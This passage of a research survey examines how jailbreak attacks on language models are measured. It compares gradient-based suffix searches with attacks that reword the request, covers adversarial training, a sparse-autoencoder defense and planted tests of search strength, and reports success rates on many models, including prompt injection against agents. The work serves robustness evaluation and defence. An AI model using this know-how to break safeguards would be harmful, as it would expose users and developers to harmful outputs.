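ADC found working suffixes against R2D2 for 53 of the 200 requests, though R2D2 would have looked immune to optimized suffixes if tested only with GCG and AutoPrompt. Sampling error can't explain that difference. Extra computing can't either, because by Hu and colleagues' count this version of ADC uses at most two-thirds as much as GCG. The optimizer therefore mattered, but the result doesn't show which part of it did. Besides its geometry, ADC differs from GCG in its momentum, its sparsity rule and its eight parallel starts, and this version runs GCG on its best suffix for 100 final steps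 if it hasn't yet succeeded.

Rewording the request worked far better than either kind of suffix search. One defense cut the success rate of GCG, a suffix search, from 90.5% to zero, but it lowered the success rate of TAP, which rewords the request, by only 6.5 points.

Zou, Phan and colleagues also tested R2D2. It gave harmful answers to 16.5% of their requests with no attack, but to only 7.8% when GCG added an optimized suffix. R2D2 may have learned to refuse requests with GCG-like suffixes, which would not protect it against harmful requests in ordinary prose.

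### Why training against one search can leave other prompts working

Adversarial training is meant to minimize a model's loss on the worst input in the allowed set. Nobody can compute that worst case, so the training uses the inputs that some attack *A* finds. In the terms of Uesato and colleagues, introduced earlier, the training minimizes

$$\hat L_A = L - \text{obscurity to } A$$

where *L* is the true adversarial risk. Training can lower the left-hand side by reducing the true risk or by making the remaining bad inputs harder for *A* to find. The objective rewards both equally. A second attack that searches differently can tell them apart, because obscurity to *A* needn't be obscurity to the other attack.

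Suppose both *green* and *blue* jailbreak a model at some position, and the Euclidean search rounds to *blue* while the entropic search rounds to *green*. A defender who trains against the Euclidean search teaches the model to refuse *blue*. If the model doesn't also learn to refuse *green*, it looks robust when tested with the Euclidean search, but the entropic search still breaks it. Repeating the search during training helps, because the Euclidean search may find *green* once *blue* stops working.

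*MixAT* (2025) measures the value of repeating the search during training. It trains models on paraphrased requests whose embeddings an optimizer has also perturbed. When the training examples came only from the original model, the share of requests that at least one attack could break rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr 7B and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B.

### Suffixes, paraphrases or embeddings

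*MixAT* also compares models trained against different attacks. The table gives its results for Zephyr 7B. PAP is an attack that paraphrases requests to make them more persuasive. The last column counts the requests that succeeded in at least one of seven tests, which include the plain request and three tests not shown here.

| Training examples | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
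| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| PAP paraphrases | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Training on suffixes stops nearly all suffix attacks but leaves paraphrase attacks working, and training on paraphrases does the reverse. Each cell covers only 40 requests, so a single request changes the result by 2.5 points. Small differences are therefore not meaningful, but gaps of more than 50 points are far too large to be chance. The exact figures also depend on the implementation. For example, PAIR broke R2D2 on 57.5% of requests in HarmBench's results but on 7.5% here.

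Some of the apparent robustness comes from models refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. R2D2 answered 30% of a set of harmless questions worded like harmful ones, compared with 97.5% for the MixAT version of the same model. MixAT has the same problem on Llama 3 8B, which answered 40% of a different set of harmless requests, down from 98%.

Training on perturbed embeddings cut GCG's success from 85% to 5%, even though the model never saw a GCG suffix. Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. During this training, an optimizer may move each embedding by up to a distance ε. A ball of that radius around one token's embedding can contain the embeddings of other tokens, so a model that resists every point in the ball also resists swaps to those tokens, whichever search method is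 used to find them. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under suffix attacks, and this bound falls as ε grows.

Their proof covers linear transformers that solve regression problems, which are much simpler than language models. In practice, training uses only the points in the ball that gradient descent finds, so it can again make successful attacks harder for the search to find without making the model robust. The ball around the original words is also unlikely to contain a complete rewording. In *MixAT*'s tests on Llama 3 8B, embedding training reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70%.

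In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had less success with embeddings. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. They placed ten adjustable embeddings in the injected text, in one of three positions, and optimized them for five or ten steps before each training update. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time against the six resulting models, compared with 1.8% against a model trained on fixed text. Ten steps always gave better protection than five, which suggests that the search was too weak. But in one position, the extra five steps also cut the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 45.2% to 25.9%.

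These studies show that protection often fails to carry over between suffixes and paraphrases, which differ in both the allowed set and the search. None of the studies trains a model against PGD and tests it with EGD, or the reverse, so it is still unclear whether protection carries over between two geometries on the same allowed set.

### Does a sparse autoencoder remove harmful prompts or hide them?

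Saiyed and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer of a model, so the later layers receive only its reconstruction of the activations there. The model's weights stay the same, and gradients still pass through the autoencoder.

The defense makes the search harder. GCG's final loss rose from 0.38 to 0.61 on Gemma 9B and from 0.82 to 1.08 on Llama 8B. The cosine similarity between successive gradients also rose, from 0.50 to 0.80 on Llama 8B. Saiyed and colleagues interpret this as the search stagnating. Successive gradients would be this similar if the suffix barely changed between steps.

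They measured success with no suffix, with suffixes GCG had optimized on the undefended model, and with suffixes it had optimized on the defended model. Each figure is based on about 218 requests.

| Model | Undefended, own suffix | Defended, no suffix | Defended, old suffix | Defended, new suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
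| Gemma 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On Gemma 9B, the defense cut the old suffixes' success rate from 77.3% to 9.2%, but running GCG again on the defended model raised success to 38.1%. Many harmful prompts therefore remained, and testing only the old suffixes would have overstated how many the defense removed. The new rate is still only about half the original. The defense may have removed the other prompts, or GCG may now fail to find them.

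The Llama 8B results are less informative about the defense, although they look more favorable to it. GCG's new suffixes succeeded on 14.2% of requests, while the plain requests succeeded on 26.1%, a difference larger than sampling error. The 14.2% therefore reflects a failed search, and the defended model's true vulnerability is at least 26.1%. Without the autoencoder, plain requests to this model had succeeded on 18.8%, so the defense may have made it slightly more likely to answer them.

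Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defense doesn't rely on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the vulnerability, because the attacker has full access to the gradients. But a gradient can exist at every point and still be a poor guide to which token swaps will help. Their gradient-free attack, BEAST, also succeeded less often against the defense, which is better evidence, but BEAST is too weak to settle the matter. On the undefended models, it succeeded on 20.4% of requests on average, compared with 30.9% for the same requests without a suffix.

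Suffixes optimized on the undefended models did not break the defended ones more often when GCG ran for 1,500 steps instead of 500. Saiyed and colleagues infer from this that longer searches don't easily defeat the defense, but an attacker who knew about the defense would run the longer search on the defended model. When they ran it on the defended Llama 8B, the resulting suffixes succeeded 64% of the time on the undefended version, up from 24% with 500 steps. So 500 steps had been too few for GCG to find the best suffixes through the autoencoder.

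Jailbreak prompts from existing collections offer another check, since a defense can't stop them by making the search harder. The autoencoder reduced their average success from 23.2% to 16.0% under one judge and from 44.8% to 41.4% under another, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. GCG's average success over the six models fell much more, from 59.4% to 23.2%. This is what one would expect if the defense made more working prompts hard to find than it stopped from working, though it isn't proof because the two sets of prompts differ. Running a relaxed attack such as PGD or EGD through the autoencoder would be a useful further test.

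### Do models keep their rank when the optimizer changes?

The table below ranks models from 1 (most robust) to 5 (most vulnerable), based on the same results from Biswas and colleagues that the previous section used to compare attacks. The last column is Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack, with each final embedding replaced by its nearest token.

| Model | GCG | EGD | PGD | Embedding attack |
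|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| MPT 7B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Falcon 7B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

GCG and EGD produce the same robustness ranking of the models despite their different geometries. Under PGD, Vicuna drops from the second most robust model to the second most vulnerable. A buyer who wanted the safer of Vicuna and Falcon would therefore choose differently depending on whether the models were tested with EGD or PGD.

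PGD succeeds more often on Vicuna than on Falcon or MPT, while EGD succeeds less often, but with 200 requests per model, PGD's differences are within sampling error. Its success rate on Vicuna is 4.5 points higher than on Falcon (95% interval −4 to 13) and 5 points higher than on MPT (−4 to 14). EGD's success rate on Vicuna is 19 points lower than on Falcon and 14 points lower than on MPT, and both gaps are clearly larger than sampling error. The data therefore don't establish a true reversal for any pair of models. MPT and Falcon also swap places under the embedding attack, but the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

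Switching from EGD to PGD changes the gap between Vicuna and Falcon by 23.5 points (interval 11 to 36) and the gap between Vicuna and MPT by 19 points (interval 6 to 32), so the shift exceeds sampling error. PGD therefore makes Vicuna look worse, relative to these two models, than EGD does, but how much worse depends on the requests. Without the 50 requests from the MaliciousInstruct dataset, PGD breaks 35 requests on Vicuna and 36 on Falcon.

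Geometry is only one possible reason for the shift. PGD's settings may suit Vicuna better than the other models. Vicuna's rank also changed in Biswas and colleagues' data when the geometry stayed the same. When they used EGD to optimize one shared suffix for all 50 requests in a dataset, it succeeded on 37.5% of requests to Vicuna, 30% to MPT and 25.5% to Falcon. Vicuna was again the second most vulnerable model, this time under EGD.

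On one dataset, JailbreakBench, a single shared suffix broke 30 of 50 requests to Vicuna, while the suffixes that EGD optimized separately for each request broke 15. If the judges were right, EGD failed on at least 15 requests for which a working suffix existed.

### Models that stay hard to attack

Llama 2 is the main evidence that a model can stay robust when the optimizer changes. It is the most robust of the five models under all four attacks. The next most robust model is at least 11 points more vulnerable under each attack, a gap larger than sampling error. This agreement would be surprising if the scores reflected only how well each optimizer happened to suit each model.

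Llama 2's measured robustness depends heavily on the optimizer used to attack it. Suffixes that EGD optimized on Vicuna, with no access to Llama 2, succeeded on 16.5% of requests to Llama 2, nearly twice PGD's rate with full access. In HarmBench's tests, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests to Llama 2-7B, and ADC succeeded on 92% of the same requests, so most of the model's apparent robustness to GCG was due to GCG's limitations.

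The ranking of the models depended less on the optimizer. Excluding R2D2, ADC succeeded on at least 96% of requests to each Vicuna, Qwen and Zephyr model that Hu and colleagues tested. Of the undefended models tested, the two Llama 2 models were the hardest to break with both GCG and ADC, and ADC succeeded on 56.5% of requests to the larger one. An evaluator using GCG would have picked the same two models as the most robust, but would have greatly overestimated how safe the smaller one was.

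Chen, Peng and colleagues provide more recent evidence that robustness can carry over to new attacks. Their final method trains on injected text that a language model has improved over 240 attempts per example. They tested the resulting model, based on Qwen3.6-27B, with three adaptive attacks not used in training. The most successful attack broke it 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the strongest earlier defense of this type. In simulated office and travel tasks, a genetic search with up to 800 attempts succeeded in 7 of 80 cases, compared with 63 for the earlier defense.

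They had also generated the training attacks against a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the protection didn't come from making prompts harder for a search on Qwen to find. But all three test attacks write readable text and don't use gradients. Chen, Peng and colleagues also report improved resistance to GCG, but they did not test the model with PGD or EGD.

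## How can a weak search be told apart from a robust model?

When an attack fails, an evaluator can check the search itself by giving it a problem that certainly has a solution. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2023, after two attacks had almost completely failed on the chat model Vicuna. Using 30 tokens, ARCA, which swaps one token at a time, made Vicuna produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases, and GBDA did so in at most 1%. But GBDA also succeeded in at most 16% of cases on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, so its failure on Vicuna might have had little to do with Vicuna's robustness.

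### Planting a prompt for the search to find

The tests use harmless text, and each starts with a fragment from Wikipedia that GPT-2 nearly always continues in the same way. For example, it almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but a few preceding contexts make it predict something else, such as a closing bracket. Carlini and colleagues tried every context of a given length, or a random million if there were too many, and made the rarest resulting token the target, so at least one context is known to work. The attack passes if it finds any context that produces the target, using 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens depending on the test. In some runs, the attack could use more tokens than the known solution needed.

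| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | ARCA passes | GBDA passes |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The target's frequency was one in a million. If this means that one context in a million produces it, 256,000 random guesses would pass about 23% of the tests. GCG tries that many prompts in 500 steps with 512 candidates each. ARCA and GBDA may have used far less compute, but the calculation shows why a pass rate should be compared with that of random guessing using the same compute.

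Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues introduced planted tests for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They replaced a defended classifier's last layer with one trained to separate slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered as much as the attack's rules allow. The second group guarantees that the attack has solutions to find. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed the test, which required the attack to have a 95% success rate. In one case, the attack succeeded on only 4% of the images. After the researchers fixed a software error and allowed more steps, it succeeded on all of them, and the real defense's accuracy under attack fell from about 60% to 1% or less.

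An attack that fails the test misses solutions that exist, so its failure on the real model is poor evidence of robustness, though it doesn't show that the real model is vulnerable. Passing the test is necessary for a trustworthy evaluation but not sufficient. Two of the 13 evaluations passed despite being flawed. One used a sound attack with the wrong labels, and the other used a test so easy that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke the defenses, since an attack can be good enough for one model without being reliable in general.

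The random-token task in *Claudini* is in effect a planted test for PGD also, because it is known to be achievable, for example with an instruction to repeat the target. On average, GCG, PGD and ADC all did badly on it, so the failures on this task are due to weak search rather than the models' resistance.

A search that recovers short planted prompts can still miss longer ones. Skapars and colleagues used SODA to recover random prompts from a small model's output probabilities. It recovered every three-token prompt, 86.7% of seven-token prompts and 13.6% of ten-token prompts. On Qwen 2.5-3B, it recovered none of the ten-token prompts. Exact recovery is harder than an attack, which may have many solutions, but an evaluator who searches for 20-token suffixes should still plant 20-token solutions.

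The test should also be run on the model under evaluation, because a defense can block a search that works on other models. An evaluator could give the defended model random harmless prompts, record the output probabilities, and use PGD and EGD to search for prompts that reproduce them. This test would still miss a defense that makes gradients misleading only near harmful requests.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

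A search can also fail because it stopped too early. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots the share of requests broken against the average computing used per request, counting only the computing up to each request's first success. These risk-compute curves cover ten models and three attacks: GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which wraps the request in one of eight fixed templates. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version trained further for safety, using 200 requests and up to ten steps per attack.

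| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% |

The safety-trained model is more robust than the original against PAIR but less robust against GCG. The ranking can also depend on the compute budget. PAIR's curves for the two models cross, so the original model looks safer at low compute and the safety-trained one at high compute.

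Ten steps are very few for GCG. Each step replaces one token, so at least half of the 20-token starting suffix remains. The result therefore mostly reflects how the models respond to a barely optimized suffix. The compute figures also look too low. By the paper's formula, a single call to the judge should take about 29 trillion operations, but several of the reported totals for breaking half the requests are lower. The success rates don't depend on these figures.

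PGD and EGD are easy to compare at equal compute because each step uses nearly the same amount. Plotting the score at each step is still more useful than reporting only the final score, since one geometry might lead after 100 steps and the other after 1,000.

### Extra replies and prompts nobody can type

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of replies per prompt can matter as much as the search. With one reply per request, GCG succeeded on 20% of 100 requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, it succeeded on 87% and 79%. The gap at 50 replies is within sampling error, so Gemma may not be more vulnerable than Llama, but Llama's greater vulnerability at one reply clearly disappeared.

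They also judged replies to the prompts from every step of each attack. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts than the ones they started with. The other attacks owed much of their success to repeated attempts. An experiment on geometry should therefore use the starting prompt as a baseline and sample as many replies to it as to the optimized prompts.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such experiments, evaluates the prompt at every step by default. It also records the compute used to find a prompt separately from the compute used to sample replies. This matters because, in tests by Beyer and colleagues, one GCG step took about as much compute as sampling 92 replies.

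The toolbox also corrects a common error in how attacks handle tokens. A search produces a list of tokens, but a user can only send text, which the system splits into tokens again. If the toy vocabulary also contained *re* and *d*, a search might find the list *re*, *d*, but the model would receive the single token *red*. Older tools check for such merges within the suffix but miss those where the suffix meets the surrounding text. The toolbox's stricter filter rejected 56.4% of GCG's candidates, compared with 54.7% for an existing tool, and changed the candidates in 94% of 3,000 runs. Together with other fixes to token handling, it raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% with the same models, requests and attack.

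Rounding in PGD and EGD takes the most probable token at each position without checking whether neighboring tokens would merge. If one geometry favors fragments that merge easily, the filter will reject more of its prompts. An experimenter should use the same filter for both methods and report how many prompts it rejects from each.

Even the software that generates replies can affect the score. When a standard method generated several replies at once from R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, they matched the replies generated one at a time for an average of only 0.45 tokens, compared with 110 tokens for the corrected method in *AdversariaLLM*.

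### One long search or many short ones

The result of a single run also depends on luck. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced one GCG run of 500 updates with ten runs of 30, then continued the four most promising suffixes for 50 updates each, which kept the total at 500. They optimized each suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200. On Llama 2-7B, the average success rate over three repetitions rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

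The improvement can't all be attributed to breadth, because the new method also selects suffixes differently. GCG uses the average loss over requests, while the new rule also takes into account the loss on the hardest requests and the number of requests with a low loss. Using this rule only to choose which suffixes to continue gave 55.0%, and using it only for the final choice gave 65.2%. No variant combines short runs with the average loss for both choices, so the effect of breadth isn't isolated.

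The study's estimates of variation between repetitions are unreliable. For one variant, the standard deviation on Qwen2-7B is 30.9 points, but the standard deviation of the average over seven models, including Qwen2, is 0.6. The other six models vary too little to cancel variation that large, so at least one figure must be wrong. In another table, the standard deviations are placeholders, according to the caption.

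Several short runs can succeed more often than one long run. If each short run has a 10% chance of breaking a request, at least one of ten independent runs will break it about 65% of the time, so a single long run would need a success rate above 65% to do better. If PGD and EGD get one run each, an apparent advantage for one geometry may come from a lucky start. A comparison should therefore run both methods from the same set of starting points and report how much the results vary across them.

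### An experiment that changes only the mirror map

Existing comparisons of PGD and EGD change several components at once, but researchers have isolated parts of other attacks. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) keeps GCG's loss and candidate tests and replaces only the gradient used to shortlist candidates with a prediction that takes less compute. *May I have your attention?* (2025) compares GCG with a greedy search that has no gradient guidance. With the same start, number of steps and number of candidates, GCG did not significantly outperform that search against the SecAlign defense. A geometry experiment needs a similar control, such as PGD and EGD with the gradient entries shuffled among tokens. If the shuffled versions do as well as the originals, the gradient isn't helping, so how an optimizer turns it into a step can hardly matter.

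The main comparison would hold everything else fixed:

| Component | Setting for every geometry |
|---|---|
| Loss | The target loss |
| Start | The same relaxed prompts, with all weights positive |
| Compute | The same number of steps, each with one gradient and one check of the rounded prompt |
| Sparsity device | None, then the same KL term for all |
| Rounding | The most probable token, with the same filter |
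| Adam | Off, then on in a separate comparison |
| Judge | The same judge and number of replies |

Testing only the Euclidean and entropic updates would show whether they differ, but not how the result changes between them. A family of mirror maps joins the two:

$$\Phi_q(\pi)=\sum_j\frac{\pi_j^q-\pi_j}{q(q-1)}$$

At *q* = 2, this is half the squared length minus a term that is constant on the simplex, so it gives the Euclidean update. As *q* approaches 1, the numerator and denominator both go to zero and their ratio approaches π<sub>j</sub> ln π<sub>j</sub>, so the limit is the negative entropy, which gives the entropic update.

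The gradient of this mirror map has entries

$$\frac{\pi_j^{q-1}}{q-1}-\frac{1}{q(q-1)}$$

The gradient at zero weight is finite only when *q* is above 1. In that case the first term vanishes, leaving −0.5 for *q* = 2 and about −9.1 for *q* = 1.1. When *q* is below 1, the first term goes to minus infinity. At *q* = 1, the entry is 1 + ln π<sub>j</sub>, which also goes to minus infinity.

Chen and colleagues prove that mirror descent can stall for any chosen number of steps, but their proof requires an infinite gradient at the boundary. The theorem covers the entropic update and values of *q* between 0 and 1, but not values above 1. For *q* between 0 and 1, they use a mirror map called the fractional power kernel, which differs from the one here only by a scale factor and a linear term.

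For *q* above 1, the update is

$$\pi^+_j=\left[\max\!\left(\pi_j^{q-1}-(q-1)(\eta g_j+\nu),\;0\right)\right]^{1/(q-1)}$$

where a single number ν, easily found by bisection, makes the weights sum to one. In the earlier two-token example, *blue* has a gradient entry 1 below *red*'s and the step size is 0.1. If *blue* starts with weight *p*, it reaches one half after about

$$\frac{(1-p)^{q-1}-p^{q-1}}{0.1\,(q-1)}$$

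steps. The table gives the results for several starting weights.

| *q* | From 1 in a million | From 1 in a trillion | From exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Euclidean) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 75 | 94 | 100 |
| 1 (entropic) | 138 | 276 | Never |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 20 million | Never |

In this example, the delay can't exceed 10/(*q* − 1) steps for *q* above 1, however small the starting weight. The change at *q* = 1 is gradual in practice, because *q* = 1.01 still needs 129 steps from a starting weight of one in a million. If stalling is what hurts EGD, its success rate should therefore improve steadily as *q* rises from 1, most of all on requests where useful tokens had lost nearly all their weight.

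### Making the steps comparable

The same step size changes the weights by different amounts in different geometries. In the earlier worked step, from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with a gradient of (1, 0, −1) and a step size of 0.5, the weight of *red* fell to 0.1 under the Euclidean update but only to 0.439 under the entropic one. With *q* = 1.5, it falls to about 0.309. Making all steps equally long wouldn't solve this, because the experimenter would have to choose how to measure their length.

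A more neutral option is to match the two updates by the decrease in loss predicted from the gradient, −*g*·(π<sup>+</sup> − π). For the entropic step above, the predicted decrease is 0.26. A Euclidean step of size 0.13 has the same predicted decrease and gives (0.470, 0.300, 0.230). Each point is the closest to the start, in its own divergence, among all token distributions with that predicted decrease. The two updates then differ only in how they distribute the weight.

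Matching every step in this way isolates the effect of the geometry, but the chosen decrease might suit one update better than the other. A second comparison should therefore tune the step size separately for each geometry, using the same number of trials for each. The final test needs new requests, and preferably new models, because in the tuning runs of *Claudini*, the loss on the tuning targets kept falling after the loss on other targets had stopped improving. Publishing the results for every step size tried would also show whether an advantage depends on one lucky setting.

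### Does the geometry change the ranking of models?

Changing the optimizer can change every model's score without changing which model looks safer. Suppose an attack using the entropic update succeeds on 40% of requests to model A and 25% to model B, while the Euclidean update succeeds on 30% and 15%. Model A looks more vulnerable under both updates. If the Euclidean update instead succeeded on 45% of requests to B, B would look more vulnerable under that update.

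The interaction measures how much the effect of geometry differs between the two models:

$$I=(s_{A,\mathrm{ent}}-s_{A,\mathrm{Euc}})-(s_{B,\mathrm{ent}}-s_{B,\mathrm{Euc}})$$

where *s* is the success rate. It is 0 in the first case and 30 points in the second. Model B can also be a defended version of model A, in which case *I* measures how much the defense's apparent benefit depends on the geometry. The 23.5-point shift between Vicuna and Falcon in the results of Biswas and colleagues is an interaction of this type, though their attacks also differed in other ways.

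Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple difference because errors in all four success rates add to the uncertainty. With 200 requests and success rates near 30%, the 95% interval for the interaction is about ±13 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction requires about 660 requests for each combination of model and geometry. Using the same requests and starting points for every combination usually reduces that number. The experimenter can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling the requests, keeping all runs for a request together.

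Success rates can also hide an interaction near 0% or 100%. If both geometries fail on every request to a defended model, their success rates are equal even if one comes much closer to the target. Reporting the loss of the rounded prompts would reveal this difference.

### Reporting the worst result over several geometries

A developer who wants to measure a model's vulnerability rather than compare optimizers can count a request as broken if an attack in any tested geometry succeeds. If the judge is correct, the resulting rate is a lower bound on the share of requests for which a working prompt exists. Testing another geometry can raise this bound but can't lower it. For example, if attacks in two geometries each break 30% of requests, together they break between 30% and 60%, depending on how much their successes overlap.

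Running an attack with two geometries takes twice as much computing as running it with one, and a second start with the same geometry would also break some requests that the first run missed. A fair test compares two geometries with one start each against one geometry with two starts. If both break 45% of requests, the second geometry has helped no more than another start would have.

Trying extra geometries, like sampling extra replies, gives the judge more chances to label a failed attack a success, so people should check a sample of the successes, especially those found with only one geometry.

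A different search may succeed even after many others have failed. In *Claudini*, the best existing attack tested on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B succeeded 48% of the time, while an attack algorithm designed by an AI agent succeeded 80% of the time.
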